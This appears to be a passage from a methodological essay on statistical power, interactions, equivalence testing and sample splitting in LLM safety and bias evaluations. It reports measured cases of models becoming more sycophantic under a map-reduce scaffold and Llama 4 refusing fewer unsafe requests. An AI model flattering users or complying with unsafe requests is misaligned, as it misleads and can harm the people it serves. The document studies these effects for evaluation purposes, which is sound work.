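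*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) recommends running a combined test first and then corrected comparisons between pairs of models. In simulations of four equally good models, uncorrected pairwise tests found at least one false difference 19% of the time, compared with 5% for the combined test. Among six real models that answered 1,497 questions, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. These tests compare average scores, but comparing effects carries the same risk of finding false differences.

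Larger studies can have too many interactions to estimate separately. *DEPART* (2026), an analysis of seven models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, treats its hundreds of interactions as random draws from a common distribution. This pulls estimates based on little data towards zero, so chance is less likely to produce extreme values.

A decisive combined test does not show which effects differ or by how much. In Gringras's data, the interaction between set-up and model explains 0.5% of the variance in individual answers, about the same as the average effect of the set-up. This percentage is small partly because most of the variance is between answers from the same model, set-up and benchmark. The set-up could still have very large effects on particular models.

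The overall averages combine very different results on individual benchmarks. Map-reduce lowered the overall rate of safe answers by 7.3 points, but the change was −19.3 points on TruthfulQA, −8.3 on BBQ, +0.4 on sycophancy and +8.4 on XSTest and OR-Bench. The multi-agent set-up changed the overall rate by only 0.8 points, small enough to pass an equivalence test with a 2-point margin, but it lowered scores by 7.6 points on BBQ and raised them by 4.1 on TruthfulQA.

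The fall on BBQ came from questions whose accompanying text contains the answer, where the multi-agent set-up lowered accuracy by 16.9 points. It raised accuracy by 1.8 points on questions where the only correct response is that the text does not contain the answer. The critic probably made models less likely to commit to an answer, which helps only on the second kind of question.

The improvement on XSTest and OR-Bench also needs careful interpretation. Some models refused fewer harmless requests under map-reduce, but Llama 4's refusals of unsafe requests fell from 94.4% to 83.2%. With only 125 unsafe requests, an unpaired test gives a p-value of about 0.004. This would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for the 18 combinations of model and scaffold, so the fall is a reason to test more unsafe requests.

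### Opposite effects on sycophancy

The clearest differences between models came from map-reduce on the sycophancy questions.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Safe answers, map-reduce | Change on sycophancy | Change over all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 | −15.1 |
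| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 | −15.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | – | – | +0.8 |
| All models | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 | −7.3 |

Map-reduce made Opus much more sycophantic and Llama 4 much less so. A developer who saw only the pooled change of +0.4 might conclude that map-reduce has no effect on sycophancy.

The two effects have opposite signs, so they differ by the sum of their sizes, 35.6 points. That is about nine standard errors if the answers are independent. Equal amounts of data came from the two models, which is the most efficient split for detecting an interaction. By the same formula as before, about 48 questions per cell, roughly a tenth of the number Gringras used, would have given 80% power to detect a difference this large.

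The average effect across Opus and Llama 4 is only +1.0 point, and detecting it would take about 300 times as many questions as detecting the interaction, which is the difference in effect between the two models. Usually the interaction needs the larger sample.

A planner who assumed that the interaction would be half as large as the main effect would have been badly misled here. Had they correctly predicted the overall map-reduce effect of −7.3 points, they would have expected an interaction of 3.65 points and calculated that they needed about 5,300 questions per cell. Using the pooled effect on sycophancy, +0.4 points, they would have calculated about 1.8 million per cell. Either result might have persuaded them not to look for differences between models.

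The assumption fails here because effects with opposite signs can cancel, so their average is a poor guide to the size of the interaction. A planner has to start from a plausible effect for each model. The estimate of 48 questions is too optimistic because it is based on the largest observed difference. If the true difference were half as large, the evaluation would need about 200 questions per cell.

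In the table, the seven pairs of models that include Opus or Llama 4 differ by at least 12.6 points, but GPT-5.2, Mistral and DeepSeek differ from each other by only 2.1 to 7.5. The study had too few questions to detect these smaller differences reliably. An unpaired analysis that compared all ten pairs of models under all three scaffolds, with a Bonferroni correction for 30 tests, would need differences of about 17 points for 80% power.

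Different starting points may explain part of the reversal. The five models' rates ranged from 11% to 49% in the direct set-up, but four of the five were between 29.8% and 33.4% under map-reduce. Map-reduce may have moved most of the models towards a common rate, which would help a model that started below it and harm one that started above it. Llama 4's rate was also too low to fall much.

Gringras looked for another explanation in the sub-questions, which mentioned the user's politics, values or opinions on 50% of questions for Opus and 26% for Llama 4. Sycophantic answers were more common when the sub-questions included these mentions. This analysis was exploratory, and Gringras does not claim that the mentions caused the sycophancy.

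### Conclusions about six models and about models in general

Gringras's analysis treats the questions as a sample and the models as *fixed*, so its conclusions apply to these six models. More questions would make those conclusions more precise. For a claim about language models in general, the models are also a sample, with a size of six, or five for sycophancy.

Treating a result about the items tested as a result about the whole group they come from is an old mistake. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) calls it the fixed-effect fallacy, a term from research on language. An experimenter who compares a few nouns with a few verbs may find a reliable difference between those words and wrongly attribute it to nouns and verbs in general. *Would you agree if N is three?* similarly argues that brain researchers who test two or three animals can draw conclusions only about those animals.

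Gringras gives a 95% interval of −8.1 to −6.4 points for the overall effect of map-reduce on the six models tested, with a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁶. If the models are instead treated as a random sample from a larger population, the uncertainty depends on how much the effect varies between them, and it ranges from −15.5 to +0.9 points. A calculation from the published results that counts each model equally gives an average change of −7.0 points, with a 95% interval of −14.6 to +0.6. Because this interval includes zero, the effect is not statistically significant for the larger population, despite the strong evidence for it in these six models.

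For sycophancy, the average change over the five models is +0.5 points, with an interval from −15.5 to +16.5. Even with unlimited questions, the interval would extend almost 16 points on each side, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from differences between models. Detecting an average change of 5 points across models would take more than 50 models. The predicted change for the next model tested ranges from about −39 to +40 points.

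These intervals assume that the models are independent draws from a roughly normal population, which is doubtful. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that models are not independent, since they often share training data and developers train some of them on text from earlier models. Six models may therefore provide less information than six independent ones would. The same paper notes that some claims need only one example. Opus and Llama 4 are enough to show that a scaffold *can* affect two models in opposite directions, though six models are too few to show how often this happens.

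Patterns across models are also hard to establish from a small sample. Gringras found that the more often a model's sub-questions mentioned the user's views, the worse its change in sycophancy tended to be. The rank correlation across the five models was 0.90, with an approximate p-value of 0.037. An exact calculation, which is feasible here because five models have only 120 possible orderings, gives a p-value of 0.083.

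The study's reliability coefficient, G, illustrates the same limit. It estimates how much of the variation in models' overall safety scores reflects lasting differences between the models, as opposed to the particular benchmarks and set-ups in the study. A value of 1 would mean that the ranking of the models did not depend on these choices, and 0 would mean that the overall score did not reliably distinguish them. For a study with four set-ups and four benchmarks,

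G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × set-up)/4 + V(model × benchmark)/4 + V(rest)/16],

where each V is a variance. More questions per benchmark would reduce only the last term. The largest source of variation is the interaction between model and benchmark, and only adding benchmarks would reduce its contribution.

Gringras estimated G at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. The interval is so wide because V(model) is estimated from only five models. Gringras left out Gemini because its sycophancy results were missing. Anand (2026) explains in *Ask Which, Not How Good* that a variance estimated from n systems has only n − 1 independent pieces of information, however many questions each system answers. If the models' scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for a variance estimated from five models runs from about 0.4 to 8.3 times the estimate. With 42 models, it would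 run from about 0.7 to 1.6 times the estimate.

Gringras concludes that the data do not support using a single safety score to decide whether to deploy a model. This is more cautious than the earlier online post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, in which Gringras reported a G of 0.000 and wrote that no composite index achieved non-zero reliability. But the interval for G already reached 0.752, so the data never ruled out fairly high reliability.

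The interaction statistic for sycophancy also fell between the two versions, from 241.2 to 183.9, and the pooled effect of map-reduce on sycophancy fell from at least +2.1 points to +0.4. The effects on Opus and Llama 4 were the same in both versions. Removing the mislabelled Gemini answers could alter a small average considerably, but not the large effects on other models.

### How much of the effect comes from the measurement

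The map-reduce set-up often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Gringras traced 150 questions through the process and found that half still had recognisable options when the model split them up. At most five of the sub-question prompts at any stage included the options. In the final step, the model had to choose an option using answers it had written without seeing the options. A lower score may therefore mean that the scaffold damaged the test question rather than that the model became less safe.

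Gringras tested this by adding the options to every sub-question, using 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and BBQ. This recovered 91% of the lost points for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and none for Llama 4, which had lost 7.5 points. The missing options therefore explain much of the loss on these two benchmarks for some models but not others.

The experiment did not include sycophancy, where the opposite effects appeared. A separate comparison using 70 sycophancy questions gives some indirect evidence. All five models gave safe answers more often when the questions were open-ended than when they were multiple-choice, and the gap was largest for Opus, at 32.9 points. If map-reduce worked only by turning multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones, Opus should have improved the most, but it fell the most. The comparison is imperfect because a judge model scored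 the open-ended answers while a program scored the others, and because map-reduce restores the options at the end. Still, the loss of options does not easily explain why the effects had opposite signs.

Gringras accepts that the results do not separate the effect of the format from changes in reasoning, and that the 7.3-point fall is not a straightforward loss of alignment. Gringras argues that the fall is still "operationally real" because anyone who runs these benchmarks through this scaffold will see it. That is a fair defence of the interaction as a fact about scores, but it gives less support to conclusions about how safely the models would behave in a deployed product, where users seldom supply a list of options.

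Scoring rules can also create differences between models. Llama 4 often reasons at length before choosing an answer, so Gringras's program reads the last answer in a response instead of the first. In one part of the study, this rule raised Llama 4's score on BBQ from 76.7% to 93.0% and made little difference to the other models. Reading the first answer would have produced a difference of up to 16 points unrelated to bias.

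Unreadable answers have a similar effect. Gringras counted them as unsafe, and under map-reduce they made up 5.7% of Opus's multiple-choice answers. Excluding them reduces Opus's loss on those benchmarks from 14.7 points to 10.7. In a large sample, a difference caused by scoring can look as certain as a real one.

### The changed analysis and the model that built the pipeline

The registered plan called for a mixed model, a regression in which each question has its own random level of difficulty. Gringras instead used an ordinary logistic regression with standard errors that allow for correlation between answers to the same question. Gringras reports that diagnostics from the mixed model are unavailable and does not compare the two methods. Readers therefore cannot tell what the registered analysis would have found, which weakens one of the protections that registration provides.

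Mixed models can be difficult to fit. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, used them to re-examine a claim that language models do worse on reworded maths problems. Several of the mixed models failed to converge on a stable answer, so the researchers switched to repeatedly resampling the questions, which changed whether several results were significant.

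To address concerns about analytical choices, Gringras reports 18 versions of the analysis with different benchmarks, models and treatments of unreadable answers. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all of them. But every version uses the replacement regression and tests average effects instead of interactions. The size of the main interactions is a better reason to trust them, since a reasonable change of method is unlikely to remove a difference of nine standard errors.

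The small average effects are less robust. ReAct and the multi-agent set-up both have significant effects in the full data, but neither does when Opus is excluded. When Gringras corrected the standard errors in the 18 versions, 13 of the 54 results became significant.

The last objection is that the study has a conflict of interest. Gringras built most of the evaluation software with Opus 4.6, one of the models under test, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Small choices about prompts or answer extraction could have suited Opus better than the others. Gringras points to the registered plan, automatic scoring, identical prompts for all models and public code, and argues that a general bias towards Opus should have helped it in every set-up. Opus instead had the largest overall fall of any model under map-reduce. Gringras still rates the remaining risk as medium and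 asks for an independent replication with software built using a different model.

The interaction remains without Opus. On sycophancy, Llama 4 and DeepSeek still differ by 23 points, or about six standard errors. But DeepSeek is the only remaining model whose score fell, and its 4.2-point drop could be due to chance. The evidence that map-reduce affects models differently is therefore still strong, but the evidence that it makes any model more sycophantic depends almost entirely on Opus, which helped build the test.

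## A reported reversal of bias that did not reappear

Gringras found interactions far larger than the study needed to detect. A test that finds no interaction is harder to interpret, because it may have been too weak to detect one. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a reversal of bias in charitable aid also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They found no reversal, so they tried to establish how large a reversal they could rule out.

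### The original finding in charitable aid

In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) gave 14 models 600 invented requests for help with medical bills, rent or education. Only the applicant's name indicated race and gender. The models rated single requests from 1 to 5 in one task and ranked several requests side by side in another. The table compares each group with White applicants, with 95% intervals in brackets. Positive numbers favour the group.

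| Names | Rated one at a time (points) | Ranked side by side (positions) |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.09 (+0.05 to +0.14) | No detectable effect |
| Hispanic | +0.06 (+0.02 to +0.11) | −0.044 (−0.090 to +0.002) |
| Asian | +0.05 (+0.005 to +0.09) | −0.067 (−0.116 to −0.017) |

A reversal is an interaction between question format and group. The evidence of a reversal is strongest for Asian names, where the interval for one format is entirely above zero and the interval for the other is entirely below it. The results for Black names are not a reversal, because the models showed an advantage in one format and no detectable effect in the other.

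### The test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra and two open-weight models, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3. They built the applications from profiles in *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026), a public benchmark of decisions by AI agents. The profiles contain no demographic information. Vohra and Ravikiran combined 12 profiles in each domain with each of Lukk's 40 names, which gave 480 applications per domain. Because every group had the same 12 profiles, a difference in average ratings could not come from a difference in qualifications.

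The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked bundles of four, with ties allowed. Some bundles contained the same profile under four different names. The models tied every candidate in these bundles, but they also did so when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties are not evidence about race in particular. All the useful ranking data came from "disguised" bundles, which mixed four profiles of different quality. Across these bundles, each racial group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each list position.

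The researchers' primary test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring reverses between ratings and disguised rankings. This test used 2,400 ratings and 750 rankings, about 8% of all requests. The choice of group was unfortunate, because Lukk had found no ranking penalty for Black names. Tests for Hispanic, Asian and female names, and for the other two domains, were secondary.

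### The smallest reversal the test could detect

The estimated interaction was +0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to +0.17. A positive value means Black applicants did better in ratings than in rankings, which is the direction Lukk's results predict.

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so its width gives the standard error and the minimum detectable effect:

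standard error = (0.17 + 0.15) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.082

minimum detectable interaction = 2.8 × 0.082 ≈ 0.23.

Lukk's effects are much smaller than this. In the hiring data, the standard deviation is about 1.32 points for ratings and 1.12 positions for rankings, so the reversal for Asian names is 0.05/1.32 + 0.067/1.12, or about 0.10 standard deviations. The pattern for Black names, an advantage in ratings and nothing in rankings, is about 0.07. A test with a standard error of 0.082 has about 23% power to detect the first and 14% to detect the second. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that the interval could contain a reversal of the published size and that this result therefore cannot support their argument on its own.

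They also estimated all twelve interactions (four groups in three domains) in a single statistical model. None was significant, but these estimates were even less precise. The interval for Black applicants in hiring widened to [−0.24, +0.28], which raises the minimum detectable interaction to 0.37.

Nearly all the uncertainty came from the rankings. In standard deviations, the standard error was about 0.017 for the hiring ratings and 0.080 for the hiring rankings. Combining them gives √(0.017² + 0.080²) ≈ 0.082, the same figure as before. More rankings could therefore make the test much stronger, while more ratings would make almost no difference.

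### Equivalence margins taken from the published effects

An equivalence test could show that any reversal is smaller than a chosen margin. Patra and Jha explain in *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) that the standard equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. Each uses the 5% threshold, so the equivalence test succeeds when the 90% confidence interval, not the 95% one, lies entirely inside the margin. Researchers should set the margin before seeing the data, because otherwise they could choose one just wide enough for the test to succeed.

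An equivalence test of the original interaction could not have succeeded with a margin of 0.10. The 90% interval extends 1.645 × 0.082 ≈ 0.13 on each side of the estimate, so it would not fit within ±0.10 even if the estimate were zero. *Equivalence testing for linear regression* (2020) describes the same problem in a simulation with 180 observations, where the power was zero for any margin below 0.115.

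If the true interaction is zero, an equivalence test needs a margin of about 2.93 standard errors for 80% power, compared with 2.8 for an ordinary test to detect an effect as large as the margin. Reaching 80% power for the equivalence test here would take nearly six times the data, or about 17 times if the true interaction were 0.05, half the margin. *Do I Even Need a Multilevel Model?* (2026) similarly finds that equivalence tests need slightly larger samples than ordinary tests when the true effect is well inside the margin, and may need far larger ones when it is close to the margin.

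Vohra and Ravikiran instead tested ratings and rankings separately, using Lukk's effects as margins. The margin for ratings was 0.090 points, from the result for Black names, and the margin for rankings was 0.067 positions, from the result for Asian names. The first 150 hiring bundles were too few for the ranking test, so the researchers added 600 more. With four applications per bundle and five models, this added 12,000 ranking slots.

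The last column of the table is calculated from the published standard errors. An equivalence test can succeed only if the value in that column is smaller than the margin.

| Outcome | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Margin | Distance from estimate to end of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring ratings | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.038 |
| Hiring rankings, 150 bundles | 0.090 | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.148 |
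| Hiring rankings, 750 bundles | 0.027 | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.044 |
| Lending rankings | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.077 |
| Triage rankings | 0.083 | 0.232 | 0.067 | 0.137 |

With all 750 bundles, the estimated difference between Black and White applicants was +0.008 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.036 to +0.052. The equivalence test succeeded (p = 0.013), which rules out a ranking penalty of the published size for Black applicants in hiring.

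It does not rule one out in lending or triage, where the intervals are too wide to fit inside the margin. Detecting a penalty of 0.067 positions with 80% power would take about 580 bundles in lending and 1,800 in triage, but the researchers used 150 in each.

The researchers disclose that they decided to add the hiring bundles after seeing the first estimate. Adding data until a result looks right can make a test misleading, but the 600 new bundles pass the equivalence test by themselves, with a 90% interval from about −0.045 to +0.055.

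The change of statistical model is a more serious concern. Five times as many bundles should reduce the standard error from 0.090 to about 0.040, but it fell to 0.027. The original model allowed for random differences between names and between profiles. The new one did not, because the original model had failed to converge on the pooled data. With a standard error of 0.040, the 90% interval would run from −0.058 to +0.074. It would still exclude a penalty of 0.067 positions but would include an advantage of that size, so the full equivalence test would fail.

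The margins also don't account for the uncertainty in Lukk's estimates. Lukk's interval for the Asian penalty includes values as small as 0.017 positions, and the hiring data do not rule out a penalty that small. The extended test concerns Black applicants, but its margin comes from the penalty for Asian applicants.

The ratings show that an effect can pass an equivalence test without being zero. In hiring, Black applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants (95% interval +0.002 to +0.092). The test ruled out an advantage of 0.090 points, but the data are still more consistent with a small advantage than with none. In lending, the advantage was 0.045 points (p ≈ 0.002). Neither result was statistically significant after correction for 36 planned comparisons, which required the smallest p-value to be below 0.0014.

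The data also don't show that the rating advantage is smaller in hiring than in aid. Lukk's estimate of 0.09 for aid and the hiring estimate of 0.047 each have a standard error of about 0.023, so the difference between them is 1.3 times its own standard error.

Combining the ratings with the extended rankings gives a much better estimate of the interaction than the primary test did. If the two are independent, the interaction for Black applicants in hiring is about +0.03 standard deviations, with a 90% interval from −0.02 to +0.08. The interval excludes a reversal of 0.10, the size Lukk reported for Asian names, but not an interaction of 0.07, the size Lukk reported for Black names.

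### Planted disparities and the original materials

A study can also miss an effect because its analysis is faulty. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and tried to recover them.

| Planted disparity | Recovered estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
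| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates rise with the planted disparities, which suggests that the analysis works. But the estimates for the two smallest disparities were not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the published ranking penalty lies between those two disparities. The check therefore shows that the study would have detected a large bias in triage, but not that it would have detected one the size of the published penalty.

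Morla and colleagues ran a similar check with a simulated model that gave Black women's names a penalty of 25 points out of 100. Their software detected this penalty, but the gaps they later found in real models were only 1.4 to 2.7 points. A planted effect is most informative when it is about as large as the effect the researchers hope to detect or rule out. Even then, planting a disparity in a model's answers tests only the analysis, not whether the names and prompts would have brought out a real bias.

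Vohra and Ravikiran also gave Lukk's original aid requests to their five models. The estimates, −0.064 positions for Asian names and +0.193 points for Black names, had the same signs as Lukk's, but both intervals included zero. The minimum detectable effects were about 0.16 positions and 0.48 points. The researchers suggest that something about the aid materials may produce the reversal, but call this a conjecture. To support it, they would need to show that the effects differ between aid and hiring, which is another interaction. For ratings of Black names, the difference between the two settings is only about 0.8 standard errors.

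Lukk's ban on ties in the ranking task, which forced the models to choose between equal applicants, probably explains little of the difference in results. Vohra and Ravikiran's models could tie the candidates in a disguised bundle but never did, and in Lukk's data the Asian penalty was larger in disguised bundles (0.075 positions) than in obvious comparisons (0.050). Lukk also found that counting tied answers as valid changed the overall penalty only from 0.067 to 0.065.

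### An apparent effect of −0.32 that came from different applications

Vohra and Ravikiran also used a subset of the hiring applications to test whether rewording the instructions changed the results. Under one rewording, Black applicants appeared to receive ratings 0.32 standard deviations lower than White applicants (95% interval 0.22 to 0.42 lower). This apparent subgroup effect was about six standard errors from zero and far larger than anything in the main data.

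The cause was how the researchers had chosen the subset. They stepped through the list of 12 profiles and the list of 40 names in parallel. Both numbers are divisible by four, so each profile was paired with only 10 of the 40 names, and some groups had stronger profiles than others. Under the original instructions, the profiles paired with Black names had an average rating of 2.96, while those paired with White names averaged 3.39. This gap of 0.43 points is about 0.32 standard deviations, enough to account for the whole apparent effect.

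When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the rewording on the racial gap was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to +0.06. They then ran a new subset in which every profile had equal numbers of names from each group, and the effect was +0.01.

More data would only have narrowed the interval around the wrong estimate, and a stricter significance threshold would not have helped either. A subset of the main dataset was unbalanced, even though the full dataset was perfectly balanced.

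Such gaps arise easily when there are few profiles. Differences between profiles accounted for 77% to 100% of the variation in scores in Morla and colleagues' data. If the same is true of these ratings, and the 12 profiles were split at random between two groups, six each, the groups' average ratings would typically differ by 0.7 to 0.8 points without any bias.

An evaluator who finds a resistant subgroup should check whether its prompts already differed from the others before the intervention. If most prompts in one language are about weapons and most in another are about fraud, an apparent language effect may be a difference between harm categories. The safest comparison uses the same requests in both languages. If that is impossible, the evaluator can set equal quotas for each harm category in both languages.

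### Simulating power with only a few profiles

The usual formulas are less reliable for a study with 12 profiles, six demographic groups and several answers to each application. Morla and colleagues estimated power by simulating the test they planned to use:

1. They generated scores from a quality level for each profile plus random variation between repeated answers.
2. They lowered the scores of one group by a chosen amount, d, measured in standard deviations of that random variation.
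3. They averaged the repeated answers and measured the gap between the highest and lowest group averages.
4. They shuffled the group labels within each profile many times to see how often chance alone produced a gap at least as large, which gave a p-value.
5. They repeated the whole process and counted how often the result was significant.

| Profiles | Answers per application | Power for d = 0.8 | Power for d = 0.5 |
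|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 77% | 33% |
| 12 | 3 | 92% | 48% |
| 24 | 2 | 98% | 66% |
| 36 | 3 | – | 97% |
| 50 | 2 | – | 97% |

An earlier version of the simulation used one answer per application, but the real analysis averaged two or three. This mistake understated the power by roughly a factor of two.

The simulation also assumes that a name has the same effect on every profile. Under that assumption, a repeated answer adds as much information as an answer to a new profile, so the last two designs have equal power at almost equal cost. Morla and colleagues recommend 36 profiles with three answers each, partly because the third answer gives a better estimate of the random variation. But if the effect of a name varies between profiles by more than about a third of that random variation, 50 profiles with two answers each would estimate the effect more precisely.

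In their real data, Morla and colleagues tested 34 combinations of model, domain and prompt style. Four showed significant differences between groups after correction for multiple testing. All four were in hiring, where the researchers had increased the number of profiles from 12 to 24, and none was significant with the original 12. White men's names had the lowest scores in all four. This is consistent with Lukk's study and with Vohra and Ravikiran's, in which minority names had a small advantage when models rated applications one at a time.

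An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench* reported a much larger disparity. It compared the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups with the difference between two repeated runs, and treated a ratio of 2.4 as evidence of bias. But the range of six random values from a normal distribution is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so almost the same ratio would be expected without any bias. Anyone who looks for the largest gap among several subgroups has to compare it with the largest gap chance would produce among that many.

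## Finding a resistant subgroup in one part of the data and testing it in another

The same problem arises when an evaluator looks for the smallest effect instead of the largest gap. If an evaluator tries a safety instruction in ten languages, chance has probably lowered the measured effect in the language where the instruction appears to help least, whether or not that language is really resistant. If the evaluator then tests that language on the same answers, the chance error counts as evidence of resistance. The usual remedy is to find the subgroup in one part of the data, the *discovery part*, and test it in another, the *test part*.

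### Why the data that suggested a subgroup cannot confirm it

Suppose an instruction has the same effect on every prompt, and the measured effects vary only because of normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. An evaluator calls the prompts with above-average measured effects "responsive" and the rest "resistant". The upper half of a normal distribution has a mean of √(2/π) = 0.80 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 2/π) = 0.60, and the lower half is its mirror image. The two groups therefore differ by 1.60, or about 2.65 within-group standard deviations. With 100 prompts, the difference would be 13 standard errors in an ordinary test. If the evaluator ran the prompts again and kept the same groups, the expected difference would be zero.

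Picking the worst of several languages is a milder version of the mistake of sorting prompts by their results, which few evaluators would do openly. Suppose the instruction lowers the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 10% in all ten languages, and each language has 100 prompts per arm. Each estimated effect then has a standard error of 5 points. The lowest of the ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard errors too low, so the worst language will typically show an effect of about 2 points instead of 10. The chance that it falls significantly below the others is about 22%, compared with 2.5% for a language chosen in advance.

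*Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (Fithian, Sun and Taylor, 2014) gives a similar example. Scientists measure many quantities and test only those whose estimates are more than one standard error from zero. Among the tested quantities whose true value is zero, 16% produce a significant result at the nominal 5% threshold. The paper's correction follows the principle that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". It lowers the rate to 5% by requiring estimates at least 2.41 standard errors from zero, instead of 1.96.

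Allowing for even one preliminary check can change a p-value substantially. In 1993 the economist David Card estimated the effect of schooling on earnings, using people's distance from a college as a source of variation in schooling. Researchers usually trust this kind of analysis only if a preliminary statistic, which measures how strongly distance predicts schooling, is above 10. Card's was about 14, and the effect on earnings had a p-value of 0.016. Bi, Kang and Taylor (2020), in *Inferring Treatment Effects After Testing Instrument Strength in Linear Models*, recalculated the p-value to allow for the check and got 0.602. Because Card's statistic was so close to the cutoff, there is probably little information left about the effect after this adjustment, so the higher p-value does not show that schooling has no effect.

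### The procedure step by step

The statistician David Cox described data splitting in 1975, and Fithian and colleagues note that geneticists now routinely find a gene region in one group of people and confirm it in another. Ruth Heller, Paul Rosenbaum and Dylan Small applied the idea in 2009 to matched pairs of treated and untreated people. As Yin and Small (2026), in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies*, describe it, they used a random sample of the pairs to decide which outcome to test and the remaining pairs to test it. An evaluator looking for a resistant subgroup can proceed in the same way:

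1. Divide the prompts at random into a discovery part and a test part. Keep each family of related prompts together, and give both parts the same mix of languages and harm categories.
2. Search the discovery part for a subgroup in which the intervention seems to fail.
3. Write down the exact definition of the subgroup and the test.
4. Work out how many prompts the test needs.
5. Run the test once, on the test part only, and report the result whatever it is.

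A family includes every version of a request, such as its paraphrases and translations. Splitting by answer instead of by family would put the same prompts in both parts, so a language that looked resistant because it happened to get resistant prompts would look resistant again in the test part. Suppose there are ten languages with no real differences between them, and each prompt has ten answers, five in each part, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers to the same prompt. The chosen language then has about an 18% chance of being significantly worse in the test part, compared with 22% without any split and 2.5% if the two parts share no prompts.

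The search can take any form, even reading the answers and following a hunch, as long as it doesn't use the test part. *An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (Chiu, 2025) offers a more systematic method. It starts from an estimated effect for each observation and looks for subgroups that can be described by a short rule of the form "(A and B) or C". A rule for prompts might be "(low-resource language and role-play) or very long prompt". The algorithm raises the subgroup's share of the data to a chosen power, then multiplies the result by the size of the subgroup's effect to score the rule. It looks for large effects, but an evaluator can reverse the sign to look for small ones.

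This exponent matters for the later test. Chiu found that overfitting is a particular concern for small subgroups with large effects, because a pattern in a few observations may not appear elsewhere. Small subgroups are also hard to confirm, because the number of standard errors between an interaction and zero is roughly proportional to the interaction's size times the square root of the subgroup's share. An exponent of about one half would therefore favour subgroups that have a realistic chance of being confirmed in the test part.

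The third step prevents a second round of selection in the test part. Small (2024), in *Protocols for Observational Studies*, describes a study that claimed hydroxychloroquine was effective against COVID-19. The registered plan was to test for the virus on days 1, 4, 7 and 14. The published paper used day 6 as its main outcome and gave results for days 3 to 6. Day 4 was the only planned day among these, and it had the largest p-value of the four reported days. An evaluator who has defined a subgroup only as "low-resource languages" has similar freedom to decide later which languages to include.

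A researcher who dislikes the result of one random split can split the data again and choose the result they prefer. Gao (2025), in *Selective randomization inference for subgroup effects with continuous biomarkers*, warns that this encourages researchers to manipulate the random seed, the number that determines the split. The evaluator should fix the seed before searching for a subgroup. Averaging over many splits would make the result depend less on any one of them, but Gao notes that different splits may select different subgroups, which are hard to merge.

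### What splitting costs

An interaction that a study can detect with 80% power is 2.8 standard errors from zero. With half the data, the standard error is √2 times as large, so the same interaction is 1.98 standard errors from zero and the power falls to 51%. Power would be 68% with three quarters of the data and 29% with one quarter.

The main alternative is to list the candidate subgroups in advance, test all of them on all the data and apply a Bonferroni correction. With nine candidates, an interaction has to be at least 2.77 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the power is also about 51%. With more than nine, the correction reduces power more than testing on only half the data does, provided that the discovery part picks the right subgroup.

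The evaluator often picks the wrong candidate subgroup in the discovery part. The table assumes that only one candidate is truly resistant, that the estimates for different candidates are independent, and that the evaluator tests whichever candidate looks most resistant. The last column is the chance of picking the right candidate multiplied by the test's 51% power.

| Candidate subgroups | Power with Bonferroni, all the data | Chance that half the data picks the right one | Overall power with a 50/50 split |
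|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 92% | 47% |
| 5 | 59% | 78% | 40% |
| 10 | 50% | 67% | 34% |
| 16 | 44% | 59% | 30% |
| 100 | 25% | 32% | 16% |

The Bonferroni correction does better in every row. An evaluator with a fixed dataset and a list of languages, such as the sixteen in an experiment discussed in the next section, should therefore test every language on the full dataset with the Bonferroni correction.

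Splitting the data is useful when nobody can list the candidate subgroups in advance. Someone reading harmful answers may notice that an instruction fails on role-play prompts in two languages. Nobody can count the other patterns that person might have noticed, so we can't correct for them by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of candidates. But a test on prompts that weren't used to find the pattern is valid however the idea arose.

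### How much data to put in each part

Putting more data in the discovery part raises the chance of picking the right subgroup but leaves less for the test. The next table uses the same assumptions with ten candidate subgroups.

| Share of data in the test part | Chance of picking the right subgroup | Power of the test if it is right | Overall power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 79% | 29% | 23% |
| 50% | 67% | 51% | 34% |
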